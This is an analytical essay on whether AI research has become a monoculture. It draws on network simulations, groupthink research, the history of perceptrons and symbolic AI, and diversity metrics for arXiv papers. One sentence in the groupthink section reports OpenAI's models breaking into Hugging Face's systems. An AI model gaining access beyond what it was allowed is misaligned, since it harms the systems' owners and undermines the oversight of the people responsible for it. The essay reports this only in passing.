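*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying, which gives you a solution somebody already has, from collaboration, in which two people with different skills can find a solution neither would have found alone. In simulations, agents connected in a line did better than a fully connected group when they mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. Highly connected groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

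Close contact within an AI lab should help discovery, because an engineer who understands chips and a researcher who understands training can together solve problems that neither could solve alone. Contact between labs more often leads to copying, since competitors can study a released model but usually can't work on it together. Someone hired from a rival lab may combine her skills with those of her new colleagues, or simply tell them the methods her old employer used.

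The experiment closest to machine-learning work supports slower communication. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better solutions to complex statistical modelling problems. The experiment varied only how efficiently the participants' networks spread information, and the groups with less efficient networks found better solutions in every trial. But participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than their current one, which makes it easy to get stuck. Frontier labs can pursue a design that does worse at first, although competition may discourage them. They also depend on close teamwork to build a single large system, which a contest between individual modellers doesn't test.

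Close contact can also have different effects on gathering information and forming theories. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied the networks of 16-person groups in a laboratory problem-solving task. In clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Researchers in a tightly knit lab might similarly run a wide range of tests on their models but interpret the results in much the same way. Counting the tests would then overstate how varied the lab's thinking is.

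### Whether varied groups beat able ones

Communication matters less if everyone thinks alike. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. In their model, each person improves a solution until she can't improve it further, and then a colleague with different methods takes over. The best individuals tend to have similar methods, so they get stuck at the same solutions.

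A group of weaker researchers can outperform a group of stronger ones if its members fail on different problems. Suppose the best researchers each fail on 20% of problems and use identical methods. Ten of them working together still fail on 20%. If ten weaker researchers each fail on half of all problems, but their failures are unrelated, all ten fail on only about one problem in 1,000. But if their common training leaves all of them unable to solve the same 15% of problems, the group fails on slightly more than 15%, however varied its members are otherwise. Labs that recruit from the same few companies risk this kind of shared weakness, which comparing individual ability wouldn't reveal.

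Hong and Page also proved a theorem that people sometimes cite as proof that diversity beats ability, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Wherever a group could get stuck short of the best answer, someone in the pool of candidates must be able to improve on it, and the randomly chosen group must be large enough to include such people. The group of top performers consists of people so alike that together they get stuck wherever any one of them would alone. Under these conditions, the random group is almost certain to do better. An employer can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular team of ten would benefit from a less able but more unusual member.

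The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution as soon as they see it. The researchers in Zollman's model can't do that, and neither can a lab that needs an expensive training run to find out whether an idea works. A colleague who thinks differently may well have the right idea but be unable to convince anyone to pay for the test.

Later simulations tested whether Hong and Page's result depends on the kind of problem. They had given each possible solution a random value, so a solution's neighbours gave no clue to how good it was. Someone who does well on one such problem may have been lucky, so her success is a poor guide to how she will do on another. When other researchers made the values change more smoothly between neighbouring solutions, ability carried over between problems, and the most able group often beat the varied one.

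Much of the work at a frontier lab looks fairly smooth in this sense. A slightly different version of a transformer usually performs about as well as the original, and someone who has trained several large models has learned things that will help with the next. Hiring the most able people for that work makes sense even if they are similar. The case for unusual colleagues is stronger in the search for an entirely different kind of system, because nobody knows how smooth that path is.

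Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, in which "mavericks" who avoid familiar approaches did much better than followers, seems to support variety more directly. Critics replied that deliberately seeking new approaches isn't always the best way to search, and that the simulation didn't show a benefit from mixing different kinds of researchers. On the second point, a group made up entirely of mavericks is homogeneous, because everyone in it follows the same rule. They spread out by avoiding one another's work, which they can do only if they know what others have already tried. A researcher at a company lab can read her rivals' papers and try their products, but she can't deliberately avoid a dead end that they never disclosed.

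## Groupthink, and whether AI labs show it

Researchers can also keep what they know from their own colleagues. Janis thought this explained several disastrous decisions by American governments, including Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. The evidence for his famous theory of groupthink is weak, so an AI lab that resembles one of his failed groups doesn't necessarily make bad decisions.

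### Janis's theory

Janis expected groupthink in close-knit groups that have little contact with outside experts, a leader who promotes a preferred answer, and no methodical way of reaching decisions. In 1982 he added a shared ideology, high stress from outside threats, and low self-esteem to these conditions.

Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail and is morally right. They explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents, keep their doubts to themselves, and believe everyone agrees. They put pressure on anyone who objects, and some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group. The group then considers few options, seeks little new information, ignores the risks of its preferred plan, and makes no backup plan.

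At an AI lab, groupthink might start with a director announcing that a new model will be ready in March. An engineer with a worrying test result assumes that everyone else is confident and says nothing. Her manager suspects a problem but leaves it out of his summary, and the director approves the release with no plan for withdrawing the model.

Janis seemed to think that members of groups prone to groupthink usually come to believe what the group believes, which psychologists call internalisation. In 1989 Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases and concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions also involved compliance, where people agree in public but not in private. An anonymous survey could reveal doubts among people who are only complying, but not among people who have internalised the group's view, because they no longer have those doubts.

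### How the theory has fared in tests

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink, none of which supported the whole chain from Janis's conditions through the symptoms to bad decisions. Turner and Pratkanis found it ironic that a theory about excessive agreement had won such wide acceptance with so little evidence. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

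The evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and many historical cases, including two studies that compared several cases. The table summarises its findings.

| Condition | Comparisons of historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Did not predict groupthink | Weak, mixed or contrary results in seven studies |
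| Directive leadership | Among the best predictors | Support in four studies, mixed results in a fifth |
| Poor decision procedures | Strong link, when combined with other structural faults | Support in three studies, no effect in a fourth |
| Insulation | Among the best predictors | Mixed results in one study |
| Shared ideology | Among the best predictors | No tests |
| Stress | Did not predict groupthink | Poor decisions when combined with cohesion, in one study |

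Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink. But in a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they know well. Leadership had a clearer effect. When leaders stated their preferred solution early, groups tended to accept it, although members agreed with it less in private.

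Cohesion may still be dangerous when a group feels threatened. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues told some groups that a video of them would be shown in training classes if they performed badly. Cohesive groups made poor decisions under this threat, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat. Threatened groups did better when the researchers gave them an excuse for failing.

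The case studies have a different weakness. Researchers usually start with a fiasco and then look for symptoms of groupthink, which are easy to find once the outcome is known. A study of 19 international crises found that US governments got worse results when their decisions had more of the faults on Janis's list. This supports the last step of his theory, but it doesn't show that a desire for agreement caused the faults.

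### Janis's conditions at the labs

The best evidence of a shared ideology concerns people who work on AI safety. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a community that grew out of concern for the long-term future, the study of threats to humanity's survival, and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. This community overlaps with the rationalist movement, whose members use forums such as LessWrong to discuss how to reason better.

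Ahmed and colleagues argued that the community's forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. In their opening example, the community influences both the career and the reading of a computer science student. She joins a club, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, traced the path back to summer camps that some members attended in high school.

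This community may also be insulated from outside criticism. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. A safety researcher could get a job, an audience and a prize without having to convince anyone outside the community.

People at a lab can share a concern without having distorted each other's judgement, because the concern may be why they joined. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 computer science graduates fear an AI catastrophe. If 30% of those 100 join safety teams, and 2% of the other graduates do, the teams will have 30 worried members and 18 unworried ones. Nearly two-thirds of the teams' members will be worried, compared with a tenth of all graduates, although nobody has changed their mind.

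Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, criticised Anthropic even though concern about safety had drawn him there. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relayed an interview with the Wall Street Journal. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but resigned that September, having concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

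Agreement within a safety team is still weak evidence about the size of the risk, because it partly reflects who applied. This selection also leaves fewer people on the team who might notice a mistaken assumption.

Secrecy insulates researchers throughout a lab, since they can't freely ask outsiders for a second opinion. Labs sometimes make exceptions. *OpenAI firings* (Geo News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI then gave two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to its offices. That is enough time to investigate one incident but not to criticise the lab's plans regularly.

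Company shares give employees a financial reason to keep quiet, since a delayed release could reduce the shares' value. The competition for staff that drives up pay also protects some critics. Curi reported that the most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable terms for receiving their shares, and great leverage over their employers. Junior engineers have far less protection. Departure agreements could also silence people if keeping their shares depended on promising not to criticise the company. Even so, several former employees have criticised OpenAI and Anthropic in public.

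Belief in a mission can make a group feel morally right, and racing against rivals can put it under stress. Coxon said that colleagues across the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". He also said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This reasoning could be what Janis called a rationalisation, if researchers use it to dismiss warnings without checking how rivals would respond. But if they are right about their rivals, every company may have a reason to continue even when its staff openly agree that the race is dangerous. That would be closer to the economists' models of competing firms than to groupthink.

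### Open disagreement

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). That is equal to about 5% of the number of researchers and advanced engineers Zeki counted at ten companies, although the two groups overlap only partly. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or not heard about the letter in time.

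The letter is good evidence that lab employees can discuss serious risks in public, but weak evidence that they can oppose their managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies welcomed it. An employee who signs a letter alongside a boss may be speaking freely or following the boss's lead.

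The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter's cautious wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or thinking it was time to slow down, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for helping to establish common knowledge. People who had wrongly thought they were alone in their worries could see that more than a thousand people in the industry shared at least some of them.

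Curi reported more direct opposition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped push the company to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Their influence on these decisions is uncertain, because executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash.

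Public statements by Anthropic staff are almost the opposite of the overconfidence Janis described. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of expressing fear in private but softening their language in the press. But self-censorship in Janis's sense means hiding doubts from the group, so it doesn't describe people who share their fears with colleagues and hide them from journalists.

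OpenAI may be less tolerant of dissent. David Robinson, who had worked on its safety systems, resigned in September 2026 and blamed the company's "unimpeded optimism" for making things dangerous. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had publicly expressed concerns about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They argued that their abrupt dismissal could damage the culture that had let researchers raise concerns. OpenAI replied that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it had found a serious breach of trust, as Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account without seeing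 the evidence. Even if it is right, colleagues who doubt it may become more careful about what they say.

Most of this disagreement is about regulation, commercial pressure and speed. Employees could argue fiercely about all three without anyone questioning scaling or RLHF. While at Meta, LeCun long opposed relying on large language models, which is one of the few well-known disputes about methods inside a large lab.

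### Whether departures correct a lab or remove its critics

Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers doubt its plan and ten of them resign. The share of doubters falls from 20% to 11%. For it to return to 20%, the resignations would have to lead eight of the plan's 80 supporters to doubt it. Resignations can therefore make a lab more uniform even if they change several people's minds.

Coxon's resignation probably changed few minds at Anthropic about the danger, since several colleagues endorsed concerns they seem to have held already. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei had signed the July letter six weeks before Coxon left. The resignation may have done more to inform the public than to correct the lab.

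Critics also leave for different reasons. Scripps News reported two resignations in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate its users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to ensure the organisation's principles guided its actions. If the people most troubled by commercial pressure leave, those who remain may find it easier to agree about how much pressure is acceptable. Critics who join another lab may improve its safety practices, and those who start companies may try different methods, but the lab they left still loses their dissent.

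### What data would settle the question

Anonymous forecasts could distinguish compliance, internalisation and warranted consensus. Before each major release, a lab could ask everyone involved for the probability of a serious incident within six months, once before the director gives an opinion and again after the discussion. If the average private forecast stays at 20% but the same people say 5% in the meeting, they are complying. If the private average falls to 5% without new evidence, they have probably internalised the director's view. If it falls because of new evidence, and serious incidents then follow about 5% of such releases, the agreement was probably warranted.

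Labs would learn very little about accuracy from one release, so they would need to collect forecasts over many decisions and compare them with those of outsiders who had seen the same evidence. The forecasts should also cover questions about methods, such as whether the next increase in scale will deliver the expected improvement or whether RLHF will fail on a particular kind of task. Comparing the forecasts of people who later resigned with those of people who stayed would show whether departures remove a lab's doubters and whether those doubters had been right.

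Labs could also check how many failed tests and written objections reached the people who approved a release. In three of the laboratory studies Esser reviewed, researchers did something similar by giving each group member some information that nobody else had and recording whether it came up in discussion. Labs could add a questionnaire asking employees whether they had withheld doubts. Esser thought questionnaires should ask people about their own behaviour because they can't know what their colleagues are keeping quiet about.

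## How neural networks were neglected while symbolic AI dominated

In the 1970s very few AI researchers worked on neural networks, which now underlie almost every leading AI system. Most of the field, and most of its American funding, had gone to symbolic AI. Critics of monoculture often cite this history as proof that a field can discard its best idea. It proves that only if researchers had poor reasons for discarding neural networks and the networks could have become useful much earlier than they did. Some of the reasons were poor, but the evidence that neural networks could have become useful much earlier is weaker.

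### What a single layer can learn

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published his first major papers on the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results and an adjustable number called the bias, and fires if the total is above zero. The learning rule changes the weights and bias only after a wrong answer. If the perceptron should have fired and didn't, the rule adds each input to its weight and 1 to the bias. If it fired when it shouldn't have, the rule subtracts the same amounts.

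Suppose the inputs are two light switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and the light should be on if either switch is up. The weights and the bias start at zero, and the perceptron sees the four combinations in turn: both down, only the second up, only the first up, both up. Its first mistake is to leave the light off when only the second switch is up, so that switch's weight and the bias rise to 1. After three more mistakes, both weights are 1, the bias is 0, and every answer is right. Rosenblatt claimed that the rule would always succeed after a finite number of corrections if suitable weights exist. Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI at MIT, didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be mathematically correct.

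No weights work for a stairway light with a switch at each end. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up, a pattern logicians call exclusive or (XOR). Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b. With one switch up, the total must be above zero, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. With both switches down or both up, the total must not be above zero, so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers can satisfy both conditions, so more training can't help.

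A second layer solves the problem. One unit fires if either switch is up, another fires only if both are up, and an output unit turns on the light when the "either" unit fires and the "both" unit doesn't. But Rosenblatt's rule can't train the two units in the middle, because a wrong answer doesn't show which of them caused it. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, reports that researchers in the 1960s knew multilayer networks could make such distinctions but had no adequate way to train them.

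### A proof and a guess

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published their critique, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. They analysed machines that process a picture through many fixed detectors, each connected to some of the picture's points, with trainable weights only on the detectors' outputs. One test problem was parity, or whether the number of dark points is odd. With two points, this is the same as XOR. They proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to every point in the picture. They also studied connectedness, or whether the dark points form a single piece. For that problem, the number of points a detector has to cover grows without limit as the picture gets larger. An ordinary program can solve both problems easily by working through the picture step by step.

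Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile", but they called checking this judgement an important research problem and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine typical. He thought researchers had barely begun to explore what more complex perceptrons could do. But he had no good method for training them either, so both sides were guessing about multilayer networks.

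### How the argument ended

Olazaran found that two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had given up before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems, where its learning method worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money for its network project in 1966 and turned to Shakey, a robot that used symbolic AI. Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. These dates don't fit very well with the usual account, in which the book ended the research. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, for example, credits the book with triggering the first "AI winter", a long lull in work on neural networks. But many of the book's arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s, so they may have done some damage before publication.

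Minsky and Papert wanted to influence funding as well as prove theorems. Minsky told Olazaran that network researchers had been seeking money for bigger machines that "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert later acknowledged that seeing funds wasted had partly motivated the work. This helps explain why they spent several years studying a rival approach, though it doesn't make their proofs wrong.

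Other researchers treated the lack of good network research as evidence against networks. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of their influential 1963 collection of AI papers because they could barely see any progress. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the lack of specific competing theories as evidence for their own. That argument works only if enough people have tried to develop a competing theory, and by 1976 hardly anyone in American AI had funding to develop one.

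People also treated the book as evidence against multilayer networks, although it left that question open. According to 37steps, a blog about pattern recognition, people who presented work on multilayer networks in that field were asked "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?" for almost 25 years. This looks a lot like an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, without checking the evidence themselves.

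Both neural networks and symbolic AI attracted exaggerated promises, so such promises don't explain why networks in particular lost out. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, expected later perceptrons to walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. Simon, a symbolic AI researcher, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Symbolic AI still kept its funding for many years after that.

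Olazaran claims more than this evidence supports. He argues that one side's technical superiority always results from how a controversy ends and never causes that ending. Yet no amount of funding would have enabled a single layer to compute XOR. His approach works better for multilayer networks, where nobody had a proof and researchers' reputations and resources could settle the matter. He returned to the dispute in a 1996 article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*.

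Minsky and Papert's accounts of *Perceptrons* changed over time. In 1981 Minsky said the book had stopped papers on perceptrons, and that it was "too good" because it left students nothing to do. Papert (1988), writing after interest in neural networks had revived, compared the standard history to a fairy tale and complained that AI researchers had taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. Olazaran suspected that Papert now had a reason to play down his part in the rejection of neural networks.

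### Where the money went

American AI research depended heavily on one funder, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). It supplied about 75% of the country's AI funding in the ten years from 1964, according to research by James Fleck quoted in Olazaran. Communications of the ACM adds that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and that there was no formal competitive review. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and gave it large grants. He then returned to MIT to run an ARPA-funded project before going back to ARPA for a second term.

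*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes Feigenbaum's description of an "in" group of leading researchers and their students. Twenty or thirty grant holders would meet for a few days, talk about science, and help ARPA plan its next year or two of projects. The people who knew most about AI were therefore advising ARPA on funding they would themselves receive.

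The size of the funding gap between the two approaches is uncertain. One of ARPA's largest grants supported Project MAC, an MIT effort to let many users share computers. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget, or nearly $770,000, went to AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer only $40,000 or $50,000. If he was right, a grant of that size was less than 7% of what Project MAC spent on AI in a year.

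But a Cornell colleague said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Some of this may have funded his other research, which included experiments on memory in rats.

Rosenblatt's colleague blamed the loss of this money on the Mansfield Amendment, which from 1970 required defence research to have a direct military use. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford faced similar demands, but when its researchers wrote clumsy statements about military relevance, DARPA's staff wrote better ones for them, as Koch and Peterson report. These are individual recollections about different agencies, but they suggest that a requirement that could end an outsider's funding could be a formality for an insider.

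Technical failure also reduced support. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the 1969 book because he wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Such benefits mattered more after growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965. Rosenblatt also had no security clearance, apparently because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War, but the Navy funded him anyway.

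The SRI group shows how hard it is to separate technical causes from financial ones. Charles Rosen had worked on neural networks at SRI, and in 1966 he took charge of a new ARPA-supported AI centre there. His team had met real difficulties with networks, but it could also turn to a much richer funder if it changed approach. Technical trouble would probably have shrunk network research under any funding system. But dependence on one agency helps explain why so little of it survived in American AI, since there was no other funder of that size to support a different approach.

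Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM, so a general shortage of support for AI can't explain the neglect of neural networks. Koch and Peterson describe rival schools within symbolic AI, with John McCarthy at Stanford committed to formal logic and Minsky at MIT to interacting specialised modules. A count of research agendas in the 1970s would have shown plenty of variety, but nearly all of them were based on the assumption that a machine should reason with symbols.

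### Survival outside AI, and the return

Olazaran names twelve people who kept working on neural networks and related topics in the 1970s: five in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan. He says the list is incomplete. Most had moved towards neuroscience and psychology. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how connections between nerve cells form orderly maps. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson were among those who studied associative memory, in which a network recalls a whole pattern from part of it. Physicists also contributed, including Leon Cooper and later John Hopfield, whose 1982 network settles into stored memories much as a physical system settles into a state of low energy.

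A psychologist could study a network as a model of memory, and a neuroscientist could compare it with a brain, even if the network never did anything useful. These researchers didn't need to convince anyone at MIT that networks were the way to build intelligent machines. Europe was a relatively good place for such work. An important British government review of AI in 1973 gave computer studies of the nervous system as much attention as it gave symbolic AI.

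The revival in the United States began largely in San Diego, where David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton belonged to a group studying parallel distributed processing, another name for neural networks. Their work depended on sustained support from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, according to the Association of American Universities. The government money behind the revival came from more agencies than before.

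In the 1980s members of the group popularised backpropagation, a method for training the middle layers. A perceptron's units are either on or off, so a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation uses units whose output varies smoothly. It measures the error at the output, then works backwards to calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect that error.

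Suppose an output unit adds up the signals it receives, its total is 0.3 too low, and one middle unit connects to it with a weight of 2. Raising the middle unit's output by 0.01 would raise the total by 0.02, so the method adjusts the weights feeding the middle unit to raise its output slightly. Repeated over many examples, these small changes can teach a network XOR and far more complicated patterns.

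Neural networks didn't become dominant until 2012, when Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-classification competition. Their network, AlexNet, had many layers and learned from a very large set of labelled images. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that this success changed both which methods researchers preferred and how they judged them. Researchers increasingly tested models with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning best.

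### Could the networks have worked sooner?

Even so, the neglect of neural networks may have been mostly reasonable. Deep learning typically needs large datasets, and Dotan and Milli note that several other methods often do better with small ones. An engineer who wanted a program to recognise printed letters in 1975 would have been right to choose one of the good alternatives, because she had little data and a slow computer.

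Computing power was a major obstacle. Terrence Sejnowski, a neural network researcher whom Olazaran quotes, estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, a calculation that took one day in 1986 would have taken nearly seven years on an equally expensive computer in 1969.

Special hardware wouldn't have solved this cheaply. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that early computers saved money by reusing one small processor, whereas a parallel network needs many components at once. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research and defended him against his critics, told Olazaran that building a large machine at the time would have been pointless.

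This is a good argument about useful networks but a poor one about the theory. A network that controls the stairway light has only nine adjustable numbers, and a 1960s computer could have trained it if researchers had known the mathematical method. A few people with modest equipment could have looked for that method. Funders were probably right not to pay for Rosenblatt's largest machines, but they probably should have supported more people working on how to train small ones.

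The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Symbolic AI is a good example. It ran on ordinary digital computers, which improved quickly for reasons that had little to do with AI, and its researchers developed LISP, a programming language suited to symbols. Rosenblatt's and Widrow's neural-network machines were partly analogue, and analogue computing went out of fashion in the mid-1960s. Neural networks later benefited from similar luck when video games created a market for graphics chips.

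The advantage was only partly luck. ARPA's favoured centres had privileged access to computers, while the neural network group at SRI had no computer for its simulations until 1964. Chance has played even less of a role in today's hardware. Dotan and Milli describe how companies responded to deep learning's popularity by designing chips and software for it. New approaches now have to compete on machines built for deep learning.

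### The cost of neglect, and how far the precedent applies

AlexNet came 26 years after researchers learned about backpropagation in 1986. If someone had popularised backpropagation in 1970, the field might just have waited longer for data and chips. But more researchers might also have collected data or adapted computers sooner, so the neglect may have delayed progress further, though nobody can say by how much. The clearest loss is about a decade and a half in which very few people worked on training multilayer networks.

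A few dozen people at most kept neural network research alive, and three produced the result that persuaded other researchers. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and one that ended well. If an equally good idea lost its last supporters in the 1970s, nobody writes histories of it now. The people who kept working on neural networks also had jobs in other disciplines, with their own funders and reasons to care about networks. A dozen dissenters inside one AI company would be much easier to lose, since a single manager could reassign them all.

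Today's agreement on large language models also rests on stronger evidence. Symbolic AI in the 1960s had mostly solved small puzzles and had led to few products, whereas large language models have many paying customers. Funding is also more varied. Rosenblatt had few funders to turn to after ARPA and the Navy, but several companies and many investors now fund AI, so a researcher rejected by one can try another.

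In other ways, alternative approaches are worse off now. Kohonen or Anderson could make progress with a small network and a university computer, but a modern alternative may need a full-size training run. Minsky and Papert also published their reasoning, so Block could identify which machines their proofs didn't cover. Today's labs usually don't publish their failed runs, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

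## What publications show about the narrowing of AI research

Published papers are the longest record of what AI researchers have worked on since neural networks returned to favor. They show deep learning, and then large language models, taking a growing share of the field. They are weaker evidence that the whole field has narrowed, and weaker still about the frontier labs, which do not publish much of their research.

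### Measuring thematic diversity

A common measure of thematic diversity, the Rao-Stirling index, takes every pair of topics, multiplies their two shares of the research by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two topics, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

Suppose 50% of a field's papers are about computer vision, 40% about language and 10% about symbolic AI. Vision and language are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.9 from symbolic AI. The diversity index is (0.50 × 0.40 × 0.2) + (0.50 × 0.10 × 0.9) + (0.40 × 0.10 × 0.9), or 0.121. If 8% of all the papers move from symbolic AI to language, the index falls by nearly half, to 0.066, because symbolic AI is the only topic far from the others.

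The same change affects other measures differently. Balance measures how evenly papers are spread across topics, without counting the distance between topics. One version is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics. Weitzman's measure uses the distances between topics but not each topic's share of papers. Calculating it involves merging the closest topics first, then the resulting groups, and adding up the distances at which they merge.

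| | Vision | Language | Symbolic AI | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 0.121 |
| After | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 0.066 |

Weitzman's measure would stay at 1.1 until the last symbolic AI paper disappeared. It shows whether an approach still exists, but not whether enough people work on it to make progress.

### Diversity stopped growing around 2017

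Klinger and colleagues used all three measures on papers from arXiv, a repository where researchers post work, often before peer review. They downloaded all 1.84 million articles, on every subject, posted there up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary, and sorted the words in their abstracts into more than 550 usable topics. They based the distance between two topics on how often both appeared in the same articles.

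Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and were roughly flat from 2017. So deep learning seems to have made AI research more varied at first, as people tried it in new settings. Weitzman's measure grew earlier and more smoothly. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed their definition of AI, used another method of finding topics, or sampled only 1,000 papers from each year. The last check matters because 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. Some versions showed a decline after the plateau, but most of the evidence suggests that diversity stopped growing, which is a weaker finding than "narrowing" implies.

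These measures also use each topic's share of papers, and AI research was growing very fast. If a topic's share halves while the field triples in size, the topic still has 50% more papers than before. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that they might therefore be underestimating the range of ideas that researchers were exploring.

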